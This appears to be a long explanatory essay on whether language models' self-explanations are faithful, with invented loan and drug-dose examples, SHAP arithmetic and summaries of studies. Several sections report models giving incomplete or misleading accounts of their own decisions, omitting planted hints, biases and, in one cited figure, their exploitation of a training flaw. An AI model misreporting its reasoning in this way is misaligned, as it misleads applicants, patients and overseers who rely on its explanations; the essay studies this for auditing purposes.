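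A lending system may well fetch the applicant's file with a tool, and the model has to draw its own conclusion from a free-text job note. The bank's system could therefore have both unfavourable conditions. Political questions differ from loan decisions, though, and the absolute rates again depended on the judge, so comparing the conditions is more useful than relying on any single rate.

Researchers supplied the hints in all of these experiments, but many biases come from training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* cites an earlier result by Chua and Evans, who found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints 59% of the time and other models only 7%. It found no such advantage for reasoning models on natural biases, such as those about race, possibly because a hint is text in the prompt that the model can refer to, while a learned bias is not. A good score on planted hints is therefore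 weak evidence that a model will disclose the biases a lender most needs to detect.

A bank can run its own version of the test. Suppose it takes 200 applications that the model approves and adds the line "A colleague has doubts about this applicant" to each. The model then declines 40 of them, and ten of those 40 rationales (25%) mention the colleague. The bank should also rerun the original 200 without the line to see how many answers change by chance. If six do, only about 34 of the 40 refusals are due to the line. Assuming all ten mentions are among those 34, the share that mention the colleague is 10/34, or 29%.

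### Omission and falsehood

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that these tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account has to leave out most of the computation, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may still be accurate in everything it includes.

They offer three pieces of evidence, all from multi-step questions. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, including more than half for some models. When the models had a larger budget for producing their answers, they mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Finally, a statistical method that separates direct from indirect effects showed that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought even when the text doesn't mention it.

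This is a good argument against calling every such explanation false. It helps a US lender less, because a notice that omits a principal reason is defective whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete. The larger budget is also of limited use, because the applicant receives only one letter, and a letter that omits the job note is still defective even if another run mentions it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes locating the indirect effect by resampling, which means cutting the chain of thought at some point and having the model write many new continuations from there. In an invented example, 55% of continuations end in "decline" when the bank cuts the text just before the sentence "The applicant's position looks unstable", and 80% do when it cuts just after. Writing that sentence therefore raised the chance of refusal by 25 percentage points. The bank could then delete the job note and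 see how often the model still writes the sentence. A drop would connect the note to the refusal, even if no trace mentioned the note.

A hint's influence may build up through many slightly slanted sentences, however, and then no single cut will show a large jump.

### Inserting a word

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed another test, which uses ordinary inputs rather than ones designed to mislead the model. The tester inserts a word into the text, for example changing "a job" to "a wonderful job", and asks for a new answer and explanation. The new explanation fails the test if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't contain the inserted word.

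A model can always pass this test by repeating the whole application in its explanation, which then mentions every inserted word, including the ones that made no difference. The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) avoids this problem by also taking into account the words that didn't matter. It measures how far each inserted word shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, then calculates the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. An explanation scores well if it mentions the words with large effects and leaves out the rest.

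Many commercial models don't return those probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2026) introduces a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which only needs to know whether the answer changed. The name refers to the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose the bank makes 100 insertions, with these results:

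| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 12 | 8 |
| Answer stayed the same | 8 | 72 |

Phi multiplies the two cells in which the explanation behaved well, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.50

A long-winded model might mention 19 of the 20 words that changed the answer, but also 72 of the 80 that didn't. It would do better on the 2023 test, failing in only 5% of the relevant cases instead of 40%. But its phi would be 0.07, because whether it mentioned a word is almost unrelated to whether the word mattered.

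Phi also has a weakness, which is that it can fall when fewer insertions change the answer, even if the model is just as selective in what it mentions. For a model that mentions every word that matters and about a tenth of the words that don't, phi is about 0.80 if 20 insertions in 100 change the answer, but about 0.39 if only two do. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* therefore also introduces F-AUROC, which isn't sensitive to that imbalance and takes account of explanations with different levels of detail.

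*Verbosity Tradeoffs* covers 75 models from 13 families, and the larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on all of its measures. Young, however, found that size hardly mattered. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found a clear improvement with size within one family of open-weight models but no clear trend among commercial ones, and they suggest that size helps only up to a point. This may partly explain why the other two results differ.

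An explanation can also pass the inserted-word test without giving the right reasons. If the model refused a loan because of the inserted word "wonderful", the explanation "the job sounds wonderful, but the debts are too high" would pass because it contains the word, but it would mislead the reader by attributing the refusal to the debts.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues turn this into a measurement:

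1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another case from the same data that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the first answer and the new case. It predicts what the first model will answer.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation added.
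5. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers compare that answer with both predictions.

They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 6/20 = 0.30, and the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 50% to 56% would give an NSG of only 0.12, because the possible gain is 50 points. NSG is negative if the explanations make predictions worse.

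The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets on subjects including heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave NSG values between 11% and 37%. The explanations helped most for diabetes (42.8% on average) and least for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

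That doesn't show that the explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, since any sensible account of heart disease might help a predictor. To check, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family which had given the same answer. In every family, NSG was higher with the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

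Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The advantage looks real but small, since in each family another model's explanation scored between 88% and 95% as high as the model's own. The explanations were therefore probably useful mostly because they reflected general good sense about the task, which any competent model could have supplied. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also note that the self-knowledge need not come from introspection, because a model may have learned about its own habits during training.

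A predictor can do quite well if it learns that high debt counts against applicants, but finding a minimal counterfactual requires knowing where the model's cut-off lies. A model may be able to convey the general direction without being able to locate the cut-off, which could explain why the results also seem to conflict with the 2025 study by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, in which models were poor at finding the smallest change that would alter their own answer.

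Averages hide the worst explanations, which led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and mostly 6% to 8% for the larger models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

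Overall, the misleading explanations had little to do with protected characteristics, although gender mattered in that example. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common than usual when the cases differed in race, sex or age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

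The evidence comes mostly from tables of facts converted into short descriptions, with yes-or-no answers. Structured loan applications are similar to these descriptions, but discharge summaries and free-text treatment suggestions are very different. The predictors were also language models, and a loan officer might draw different conclusions from the same explanation. Successful prediction is evidence about a model's behaviour, not its computation. An explanation that cites debt would predict well even if the model relied on another feature correlated with debt.

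### Why the results point in different directions

Some findings so far show that models' explanations omit most of what influences their outputs, while others show that explanations are always useful on average. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A planted hint tests whether the explanation includes one cause chosen by the tester. NSG measures how much explanations help across many cases, most of which may not involve the cause that matters to a given applicant.

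Suppose the bank tests a rationale that cites debt payments and missed payments but omits the job note. It uses 100 similar applications, of which 90 differ from the original in their figures and ten lack the job note. These are the numbers of correct predictions:

| | 90 applications with different figures | 10 applications without the job note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rationale | 75 | 5 | 80 |
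| With the rationale | 86 | 0 | 86 |

NSG is again 0.30, a good result by current standards. But every prediction about the job note based on the rationale was wrong, and this applicant was refused because of the job note. A validator who cares about the whole portfolio might reasonably be satisfied with the rationale, but someone writing to this applicant shouldn't be.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, apply a stricter standard and get a worse result. They call an explanation sufficient if other inputs that fit it would get the same answer. The model explains an answer, then writes alternative inputs that fit its explanation, and the researchers check whether it answers those in the same way. For the invented loan, the model would make up several applicants with heavy debts and missed payments. If it approved some of them, its explanation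 of the refusal would not be sufficient.

The test ought to favour the model, because the model chooses the alternative inputs itself. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found the explanations insufficient, and larger or better-performing models did no better. This is compatible with a positive NSG, because an explanation can remove a third of a predictor's errors and leave the rest.

They also prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another, unless it completely determines the output. "Heavy debts and missed payments" might be sufficient for applicants with low incomes but not for those with high ones. So a bank can't assume that a score from a public dataset holds for its own customers.

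Dhaini and colleagues ranked explanations with two published measures of faithfulness and found that the rankings could differ substantially. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "90% faithful" therefore means very little unless the vendor specifies the test, the inputs and the judge.

### The objection that the tests don't fit

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They doubt the assumptions behind such tests, and they see reason to distrust the explanations themselves because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer. They also warn that artificially altered inputs can distort the results. A model may refuse to respond to a strange text, or pick up on hidden patterns in text written by a language model, and so do well on a test for the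 wrong reasons.

This is partly right, and testers can address some of it. They can account for randomness by repeating runs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this to work out how well a perfect predictor could have done, given that the models don't always repeat their answers. For Qwen3-32B, NSG could have reached 77.8%, but the measured value was 35.6%. For a model in the Gemma 3 family, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall, at least in those two models. The study also takes its pairs of cases from real records, which avoids most of the problems with artificial text.

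The prediction test also doesn't require equal answers to come from equal reasoning, because it doesn't measure reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention simulatability only in a footnote, setting it aside as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't really answer this point. The advantage of a model's own explanations is weak evidence against the claim that models have no access to their own workings.

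Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that removing part of the input can still expose false claims in a rationale. If a rationale attributes the refusal to the missed payments, but the decision stays the same when every mention of them is removed, the rationale has probably misstated the model's reasons.

None of these tests can show that the text matches what happened inside the network, and because models are sensitive to wording, a result for one prompt may not hold for another. Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer people to treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh up, rather than as reports of how the model reached its answer. A doctor can often do that by checking the cited evidence against the patient's notes. A lender can weigh up the model's arguments too, but its letter to the applicant must still give the factors that it "actually considered or scored", and a good argument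 for refusing the loan doesn't establish what those were.

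## Explaining a credit decision

Lenders can use a language model to judge the applicant, as in the invented refusal, or only to word the decision of a conventional scoring model. Evite and colleagues write that financial institutions are experimenting with the second use for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers, but this falls short of documented routine use. The main experiments in this area use public records of past loans, not a named lender's live decisions, so they show how the methods perform but not how banks, insurers or supervisors use them.

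### How SHAP values work

Most of these experiments use SHAP values as the standard for comparison. To calculate them for the invented refusal, the bank runs the application with every combination of three items included or left out, keeping income and everything else in, and records the probability of "decline" each time.

| Items included | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.30 |
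| Debt payments | 0.40 |
| Missed payments | 0.33 |
| Job note | 0.44 |
| Debt payments, missed payments | 0.45 |
| Debt payments, job note | 0.60 |
| Missed payments, job note | 0.51 |
| All three | 0.69 |

The effect of the job note depends on what the model already has. The note adds 0.14 by itself, 0.20 after the debt payments, 0.18 after the missed payments, and 0.24 after both. The three items can go into the application in six different orders. The note comes first in two of them, last in two, and directly after one other item in the remaining two. Its SHAP value is the average over all six:

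(0.14 + 0.14 + 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.24) / 6 = 0.19

The same calculation gives 0.14 for the debt payments and 0.06 for the missed payments. The three values add up to 0.39, the gap between 0.30 and 0.69. Occlusion would score the items at 0.24, 0.18 and 0.09. Those add up to 0.51, which is more than the gap, because the items reinforce each other and occlusion counts their joint effect more than once.

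With F features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (F − |S| − 1)! / F!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Each extra feature doubles the number of runs, because every existing combination must be run with and without it. Three features need eight runs and ten need 1,024. If the bank treats each token of a 200-token application as a feature, it needs 2^200 runs, a number with 61 digits.

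The bank also has to decide what "absent" means. In the table, it means that the item is deleted, but many tools replace the item with another applicant's value. The earlier tests on the missed payments showed that these two methods can give quite different results.

### Making SHAP affordable

The time needed to compute Shapley values is rarely a problem for scoring models built from decision trees, because a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP exploits their structure, as *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) notes. No similar algorithm is in common use for language models, so researchers sample a few random token orders and group tokens into larger units.

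In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) explained decisions on loan applications with 21 features by sampling four orders of the features and filling in absent ones from five typical profiles. By their count, this takes 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 model calls per applicant, while the exact calculation would need over two million combinations. (Their rule for choosing the number of orders assumes about 42 evaluations per order instead of 22, which would make it roughly 840 calls.) Either number is manageable for their audit of 250 loans, but it's a lot of computation to run for every applicant.

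Sampling makes the scores less precise. In the three-item example, the debt payments get more credit than the job note in every order that starts with the note. If the bank averaged over four random orders, debt would wrongly rank first about one time in 15. With 21 features, such errors have more chances to occur, and AlMarri, Marti and colleagues give no margin of error for their scores. A bank can get a rough one by repeating the calculation with new random orders and seeing how much the ranking changes.

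Grouping reduces 200 tokens to perhaps 20 facts, but each fact then gets a single score. If the job note scores 0.19, a reader can't tell whether the model reacted to the change of job or to how the applicant wrote about it. The writing could plausibly matter, since *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested seven models on three tasks, including loan approval, and detected formality of writing among the influences the models didn't mention.

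### Language models against a conventional scoring model

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues compared three open-weight language models with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. They used data on about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform, made between 2007 and 2016. LightGBM trained on 80% of the loans. The language models saw no examples before estimating the probability that each borrower would repay.

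The usual measure here is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one. Guessing gives 0.50. LightGBM scored 0.73, Gemma 2 9B 0.67, Llama 3.1 8B 0.65 and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.61. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

So a lender that replaced LightGBM with one of these models would get worse predictions that are also harder to explain. But the comparison is a bit unfair to the language models because the researchers removed the borrower's job title and the loan's title. LightGBM couldn't easily have used that text, and reading text is the main reason to want a language model here. All three models are also small by current standards. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* reports that a language model trained specifically for mortgage approval came close to XGBoost, another tree-based program, and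 beat GPT-5.

The SHAP values showed that all the models relied on broadly similar features, such as income, interest rate and LendingClub's own risk rating. That rating appears in the data twice, as a grade (A to G) and as a finer sub-grade (A1 to G5). The average score was higher for sub-grade in LightGBM (0.062, against 0.013 for grade) and higher for grade in Gemma (0.079, against 0.046 for sub-grade), but this difference means very little because the sub-grade already contains the grade.

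Other differences are harder to dismiss. Loan length was LightGBM's third most important feature, at 0.023, but had almost no effect on Gemma's estimates, at 0.002. A higher interest rate raised the estimated chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM's pattern seems odd, and may reflect what the interest rate adds once the risk rating is known. The language models' pattern is what anyone with a general idea of lending would expect. A bank therefore can't run SHAP on its old scoring model and use the results to explain a language model's decisions.

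### Asking the models which way a feature counts

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues also asked each of the three language models whether a given feature would affect repayment positively, negatively or not at all. All three classed a high debt-to-income ratio as negative, but at high levels of debt, Gemma's SHAP values showed the ratio counting in the borrower's favour.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, turned this comparison into a score, with four language models and three tasks:

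- predicting which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year (271 did)
- predicting repayment of 79,206 LendingClub loans
- predicting which of 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would not have their licence renewed within a month (478 did not)

For each numerical feature, they calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values over a sample of 250 cases. They labelled the feature positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between. Then they checked whether the model had given the same label when asked. Guessing evenly among the three labels would match a third of the time. The table gives the results for prompts that also asked for a short rationale, with each model's ROC-AUC in brackets.

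| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% (0.64) | 67% (0.67) | 40% (0.60) | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% (0.52) | 58% (0.62) | 53% (0.44) | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% (0.62) | 58% (0.65) | 33% (0.57) | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% (0.63) | 25% (0.59) | 33% (0.43) | 29.4% |

The predictions were weak. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues write that performance was consistently above chance, but Llama and Qwen both scored below 0.50 on licence expiry. A model that predicts this badly may not use the features in any stable way that an explanation could describe.

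The percentages are also based on very few features, so on loan repayment a difference of one feature changes the score by eight percentage points. Asking for a rationale raised every model's average score but lowered the score in four of the twelve combinations of model and task.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suspect that the models base their answers on the names of the features. A word such as "profit" or "liabilities" suggests a direction, regardless of how the model uses the number in its prediction. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels such as f1 and f2 to see whether the bias disappears.

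### When SHAP and the explanation disagree

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues conclude that the models have poor awareness of how they make predictions. That may be right, but their method could produce low agreement even if this awareness were fairly good.

One problem is that "positive" is ambiguous in the bankruptcy task, where the "positive" outcome is going bankrupt. A model that calls high profits "positive" may mean they are good for the company, but the scoring would count that sensible answer as an error. In the loan repayment task, the positive outcome is also the good one, so the ambiguity disappears. Llama and Mistral did much better on this task than on bankruptcy, which fits this explanation, although Qwen did slightly worse.

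SHAP explanations can also be misleading because the method may test the model on unrealistic applicants. When it mixes one borrower's features with another's, it may create an applicant with grade A and sub-grade E4, or with a monthly instalment that doesn't match the size of the loan. The model's output for such applicants may tell us little about how it treats real people. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an argument by Awasthi that methods like SHAP carry three compliance risks: the approximation may misrepresent the model, the scores can vary between runs, and a high score doesn't establish that the feature caused the prediction.

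The question put to the models was also general, whereas a rationale for a refusal concerns one applicant. A feature that usually counts against people may have made no difference to that applicant. Low agreement on general questions is a reason for caution about such rationales, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

Testing the model directly can settle a disagreement between Gemma's self-description and the SHAP values. The bank could take 200 real applications, raise only the debt-to-income ratio by ten points in each, and compare Gemma's estimates before and after. If the estimates fall, the self-description was correct and the SHAP values were misleading. If they rise, the self-description was wrong. Until someone runs this test, a mismatch is a reason to distrust both.

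### Wording another model's reasons

A language model can explain a credit decision more easily when a conventional model makes the decision, provided that the language model receives the attribution scores. Geng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained two scoring models, logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and XGBoost, on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features.

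The language models first received a ranking of the features for each loan and were asked to return it as a ranked list. Claude made the only mistake in 3,000 outputs, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of a feature about delinquencies.

The language models then received the applicant's data, the scoring model's predicted probability and the actual outcome of the loan, but this time not the ranking, and had to name the four features that mattered most. Picking four of the 24 features at random would identify 16.7% of the top four on average.

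| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Three of the six results without examples are well below chance. The reference ranking for logistic regression may partly explain this. It multiplies each feature's weight by its value, so unless the features are centred first, a feature with a large value for nearly everybody can rank first without distinguishing this applicant from any other. The XGBoost results don't have this problem but are still poor. The language models were probably guessing from what usually matters in lending.

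The near-perfect copying is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the task involved neither writing sentences nor indicating whether each feature counted for or against the applicant, which a letter has to make clear. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tested a system that writes prose. They combined SHAP and LIME scores for a credit model and passed the top four drivers, with their signs, to Microsoft's phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In one case they audited, phi-2 described three of the four as raising the applicant's risk when the scores showed that they lowered it.

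This is a single case, so it doesn't give an error rate, and phi-2 is tiny, so a current model would probably do better. The scores were also unreliable, since SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently (Kendall's τ was 0.43). The direction of some features' effects also varied between applicants. Income pushed the prediction in its more common direction for only 53% of applicants, so a language model that relied on general expectations about income would be wrong nearly half the time.

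Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after the model has written it. A basic check is to confirm that each feature in the letter is on the list of drivers and that the stated direction matches the sign. Their results also give banks a reason to consider a simpler scoring model, because their elaborate ensemble caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than an ordinary random forest.

This check is needed even when readers find an explanation convincing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* cites a survey in which over 90% of non-experts found stories written from SHAP values convincing, but Phi-2's reversed account would probably have convinced most of them too.

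### Attention maps in finance

These credit experiments compare SHAP values with other scores or with written explanations, but they include no results for attention maps. The closest work is in Miola's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Reliable AI for the Financial Domain*, which examines how a transformer looks up a value in a table. It uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Unlike a visualisation of attention weights, this can show that a particular attention head affects the output. But finding a number in a table is a small part of assessing a loan, so a bank that wants to include attention maps in its credit files would have to validate them itself.

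### The claim that no current method is good enough

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Guo and colleagues argued that current methods cannot satisfy the explanation rules for financial systems based on language models. They reviewed six regulatory frameworks, including the EU AI Act, and objected to three methods: exact SHAP values over tokens are impossible to compute, LIME can rank the same input's features differently from one run to the next, and chains of thought leave out what really influenced the answer. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on where firms may use these models.

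*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on how regulators can address AI explainability, warns that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. These weaknesses are real, but they do not necessarily mean that the techniques cannot explain a credit decision.

The most striking figure, that only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the bias, appears to come from the 2023 experiments with planted features by Turpin and colleagues. The claim that models mentioned exploiting a flaw in their training less than 2% of the time matches the 2025 work of Chen and colleagues. Neither study was about lending, and Young's more recent tests found that models mentioned such influences far more often. Guo and colleagues add that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that Americans owe over $5 trillion in consumer credit. But the 72% covers AI of every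 kind, and the $5 trillion is all outstanding consumer credit, however the lender made its decision, so neither figure measures how many people a language model has turned down.

Exact SHAP is impossible, but that doesn't make SHAP unusable. No rule discussed so far requires exact Shapley values, and 440 calls per applicant are feasible for a disputed case. LIME's instability can be measured and reduced with more samples. The three objections also don't apply to the most direct evidence available, which comes from changing the application and running it again.

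Guo and colleagues consider six counterarguments, including hybrid systems and outcome-based regulation. The argument for hybrid systems is strong if a conventional model makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter. TreeSHAP can then compute the scores with little computing power, and a clerk can check the letter against them. Under outcome-based regulation, regulators would judge lenders by results, such as differences in approval rates between groups. That could expose discrimination, but it would not give rejected applicants any reasons.

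Guo and colleagues' position is hardest to answer when a language model reads free text and makes the decision itself. The bank can show that the facts it tested affected the decision, but it can't show that it tested everything. If the applicant's spelling counted heavily against them and nobody thought to vary it, the notice omits a principal reason. "Cannot satisfy" is too strong as a general claim, but a bank that sends out a language model's own rationale without checking it has no good answer to their objection.

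### Two notices for the invented applicant

Suppose the bank has confirmed the probabilities in the invented case. The evidence would support this statement:

> We declined your application mainly because you recently changed jobs, your debt payments are high relative to your income, and your credit record shows missed payments.

The job change comes first because it has the highest SHAP value and because deleting the note turns the refusal into an approval. Lower debt payments also change the answer. Omitting the missed payments would be hard to defend, because replacing them with a clean record had the largest effect of the three edits the bank tried earlier. A bank that relies on SHAP alone might still leave them out, because their SHAP value, which is based on deleting them, is only 0.06.

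The stated reason shouldn't claim more than the tests support. "Irregular employment" would be wrong, since the note mentions only one change of job. Before citing even a "recent change of job", the bank should test the model with the note reworded, as it would for any counterfactual, and with a note about a long-standing job.

Even a true reason for a refusal may be bad advice. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, collected 141,750 explanations of refusals from 20 language models, under rules for matters such as public housing and access to software. In one case, a family was over the asset limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact ruled them out. The model mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on the explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% cited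 nothing that the person could change to get a different decision. Judge models passed nearly all the explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge caught the problem when asked whether acting on them would work.

The rules that Arunkumar tested were not credit rules, and the invented model weighs facts against each other, so one improvement can be enough. But if the bank also refuses everyone with a recent missed payment before the model sees the file, paying off debt won't help. That is one reason why the evidence doesn't support this notice:

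> We declined your application because your debt payments exceed our limit of 40% of your income. If you bring them below 40%, we will approve your loan.

It sounds more helpful, and a loan officer might well prefer it, but it leaves out the job change and the missed payments. It also states a limit of 40%, which the bank's tests didn't establish. And it presents approval as certain, although at 39% the model would approve the application only 54% of the time if the bank samples its answers.

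## Explaining a clinical suggestion

In the earlier example, a model suggests a lower dose of a drug and cites the patient's kidney function. A doctor who checks the cited evidence, as the FDA expects in its guidance, still doesn't know whether the model would have suggested the same dose for a patient with healthy kidneys. This is harder to test than in lending because a patient's notes may mention one disease in five places. The findings also all describe the same body, so each one limits what the others can plausibly be.

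Few researchers have tested whether removing evidence changes a model's answer to a clinical question. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call faithfulness the weakest area in the evaluation of clinical reasoning and report only one clinical study that ran this test. That count is too low. At least three groups have run it, though all three used exam questions rather than real patients' notes. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's success on exam questions only weakly predicts its success on real cases, and results about its explanations may transfer just as badly.

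### An attention map with the expected diseases on it

Before an operation, an anaesthetist grades the patient's fitness from I (healthy) to V (not expected to survive without the operation). In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B to assign this grade from the notes of a hospital in Taiwan. They trained it on 17,143 patients and tested it on 4,899.

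To draw their maps, they averaged the last layer's attention weights over all the heads and joined word pieces into phrases. They then ranked the phrases by how much attention the output position gave them. For one grade III patient, the top 30 included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old", which an anaesthetist would look for. Maps for patients of grades II and IV looked similar, apart from a few words with little clinical meaning.

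Chen and colleagues write that the maps "further confirm" that the model focuses on such terms, as a clinician would. Elsewhere they call the maps exploratory and say that attention may reflect statistical correlations rather than faithful reasoning. The second description is better, because the model might attend heavily to "cirrhosis" and then not use it in later steps. An anaesthetist who approves of the map is comparing it with their own reasons for the grade, so their approval measures only how plausible the map is.

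The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because thirty phrases picked at random would probably include several diseases too. Notes on surgical patients consist largely of clinical terms, and Chen and colleagues had already removed common English words such as "the" from the earlier discharge notes.

A deletion test would add some evidence of faithfulness. The hospital could take 200 patients, delete every mention of the most shaded disease from each patient's notes, and record how far the probability of the model's grade falls. Then it would restore the notes and repeat the test with a disease that the map left pale. If the average fall is 0.20 for the shaded diseases and 0.03 for the pale ones, the maps are informative about what the model depends on. If the falls are 0.20 and 0.18, an anaesthetist can't use the shading to tell which disease mattered. The sample should include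 patients whom the model graded wrongly, because doctors most need the explanation in those cases. Chen and colleagues report that the model misgraded every grade I patient in the test set, and a map for one of those patients would presumably also have some clinical words among the most shaded.

Chen and colleagues ran one test of this general kind, although not on the maps. The notes include the anaesthetist's plan for the operation, which the anaesthetist may have written with a grade already in mind. Without the plan, the model graded 73.4% of patients correctly, down from 78.0%. (Answering "II" for everybody would have been right for about 62%, and XGBoost graded 81.5% correctly.) So the model's success depended partly on a clue to the anaesthetist's own opinion, which a doctor would be unlikely to guess from a map with "cirrhosis" and "diabetes" near the top.

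Before the notes reached the model, software converted laboratory values into words such as "anemia" and wrote "normal" when a result was missing. An explanation that cites normal kidney function could therefore be faithful to the model's input and still mislead a doctor if nobody had tested the patient's kidneys.

Chen and colleagues also had the model write rationales and asked two anaesthetists to rate 40 of them. In 86% of the ratings the rationale contained no unsupported facts, and in 91% it fitted the principles of the grading system. These ratings are useful for a text that will go into a patient's file, but they don't measure faithfulness. The raters didn't see the model's predicted grade, so they couldn't even check that the rationale argued for it. The rationales also came from a different prompt from the one that produced the grades in the main test, and asking for reasons can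 change a model's answer.

### Comparing what changes the answer with what the explanation mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a more direct test, which they call causal concept faithfulness. A concept here is a piece of information in the question, such as the patient's age or vital signs, however many words it takes up. The test resembles the correlational test for inserted words, except that it uses facts that were already in the case:

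1. A second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question.
2. The second model rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else left alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers measure how far the change shifted the answers.
5. They measure how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer.
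6. They calculate the correlation between the two measurements across all the concepts.

For step 4 they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

effect = Σ P′(answer) × ln[P′(answer) / P(answer)]

P is the probability of each answer to the original question, P′ is its probability after the change, and ln is the natural logarithm. The effect is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If a concept has several alternative values, the effect is the average over them.

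Here are invented figures for the dose suggestion, where the model must choose between lowering the dose and keeping it:

| Concept removed | Runs that lower the dose | Effect | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | | |
| Kidney result | 30% | 0.58 | 95% |
| Second drug | 50% | 0.22 | 10% |
| Age | 75% | 0.01 | 60% |

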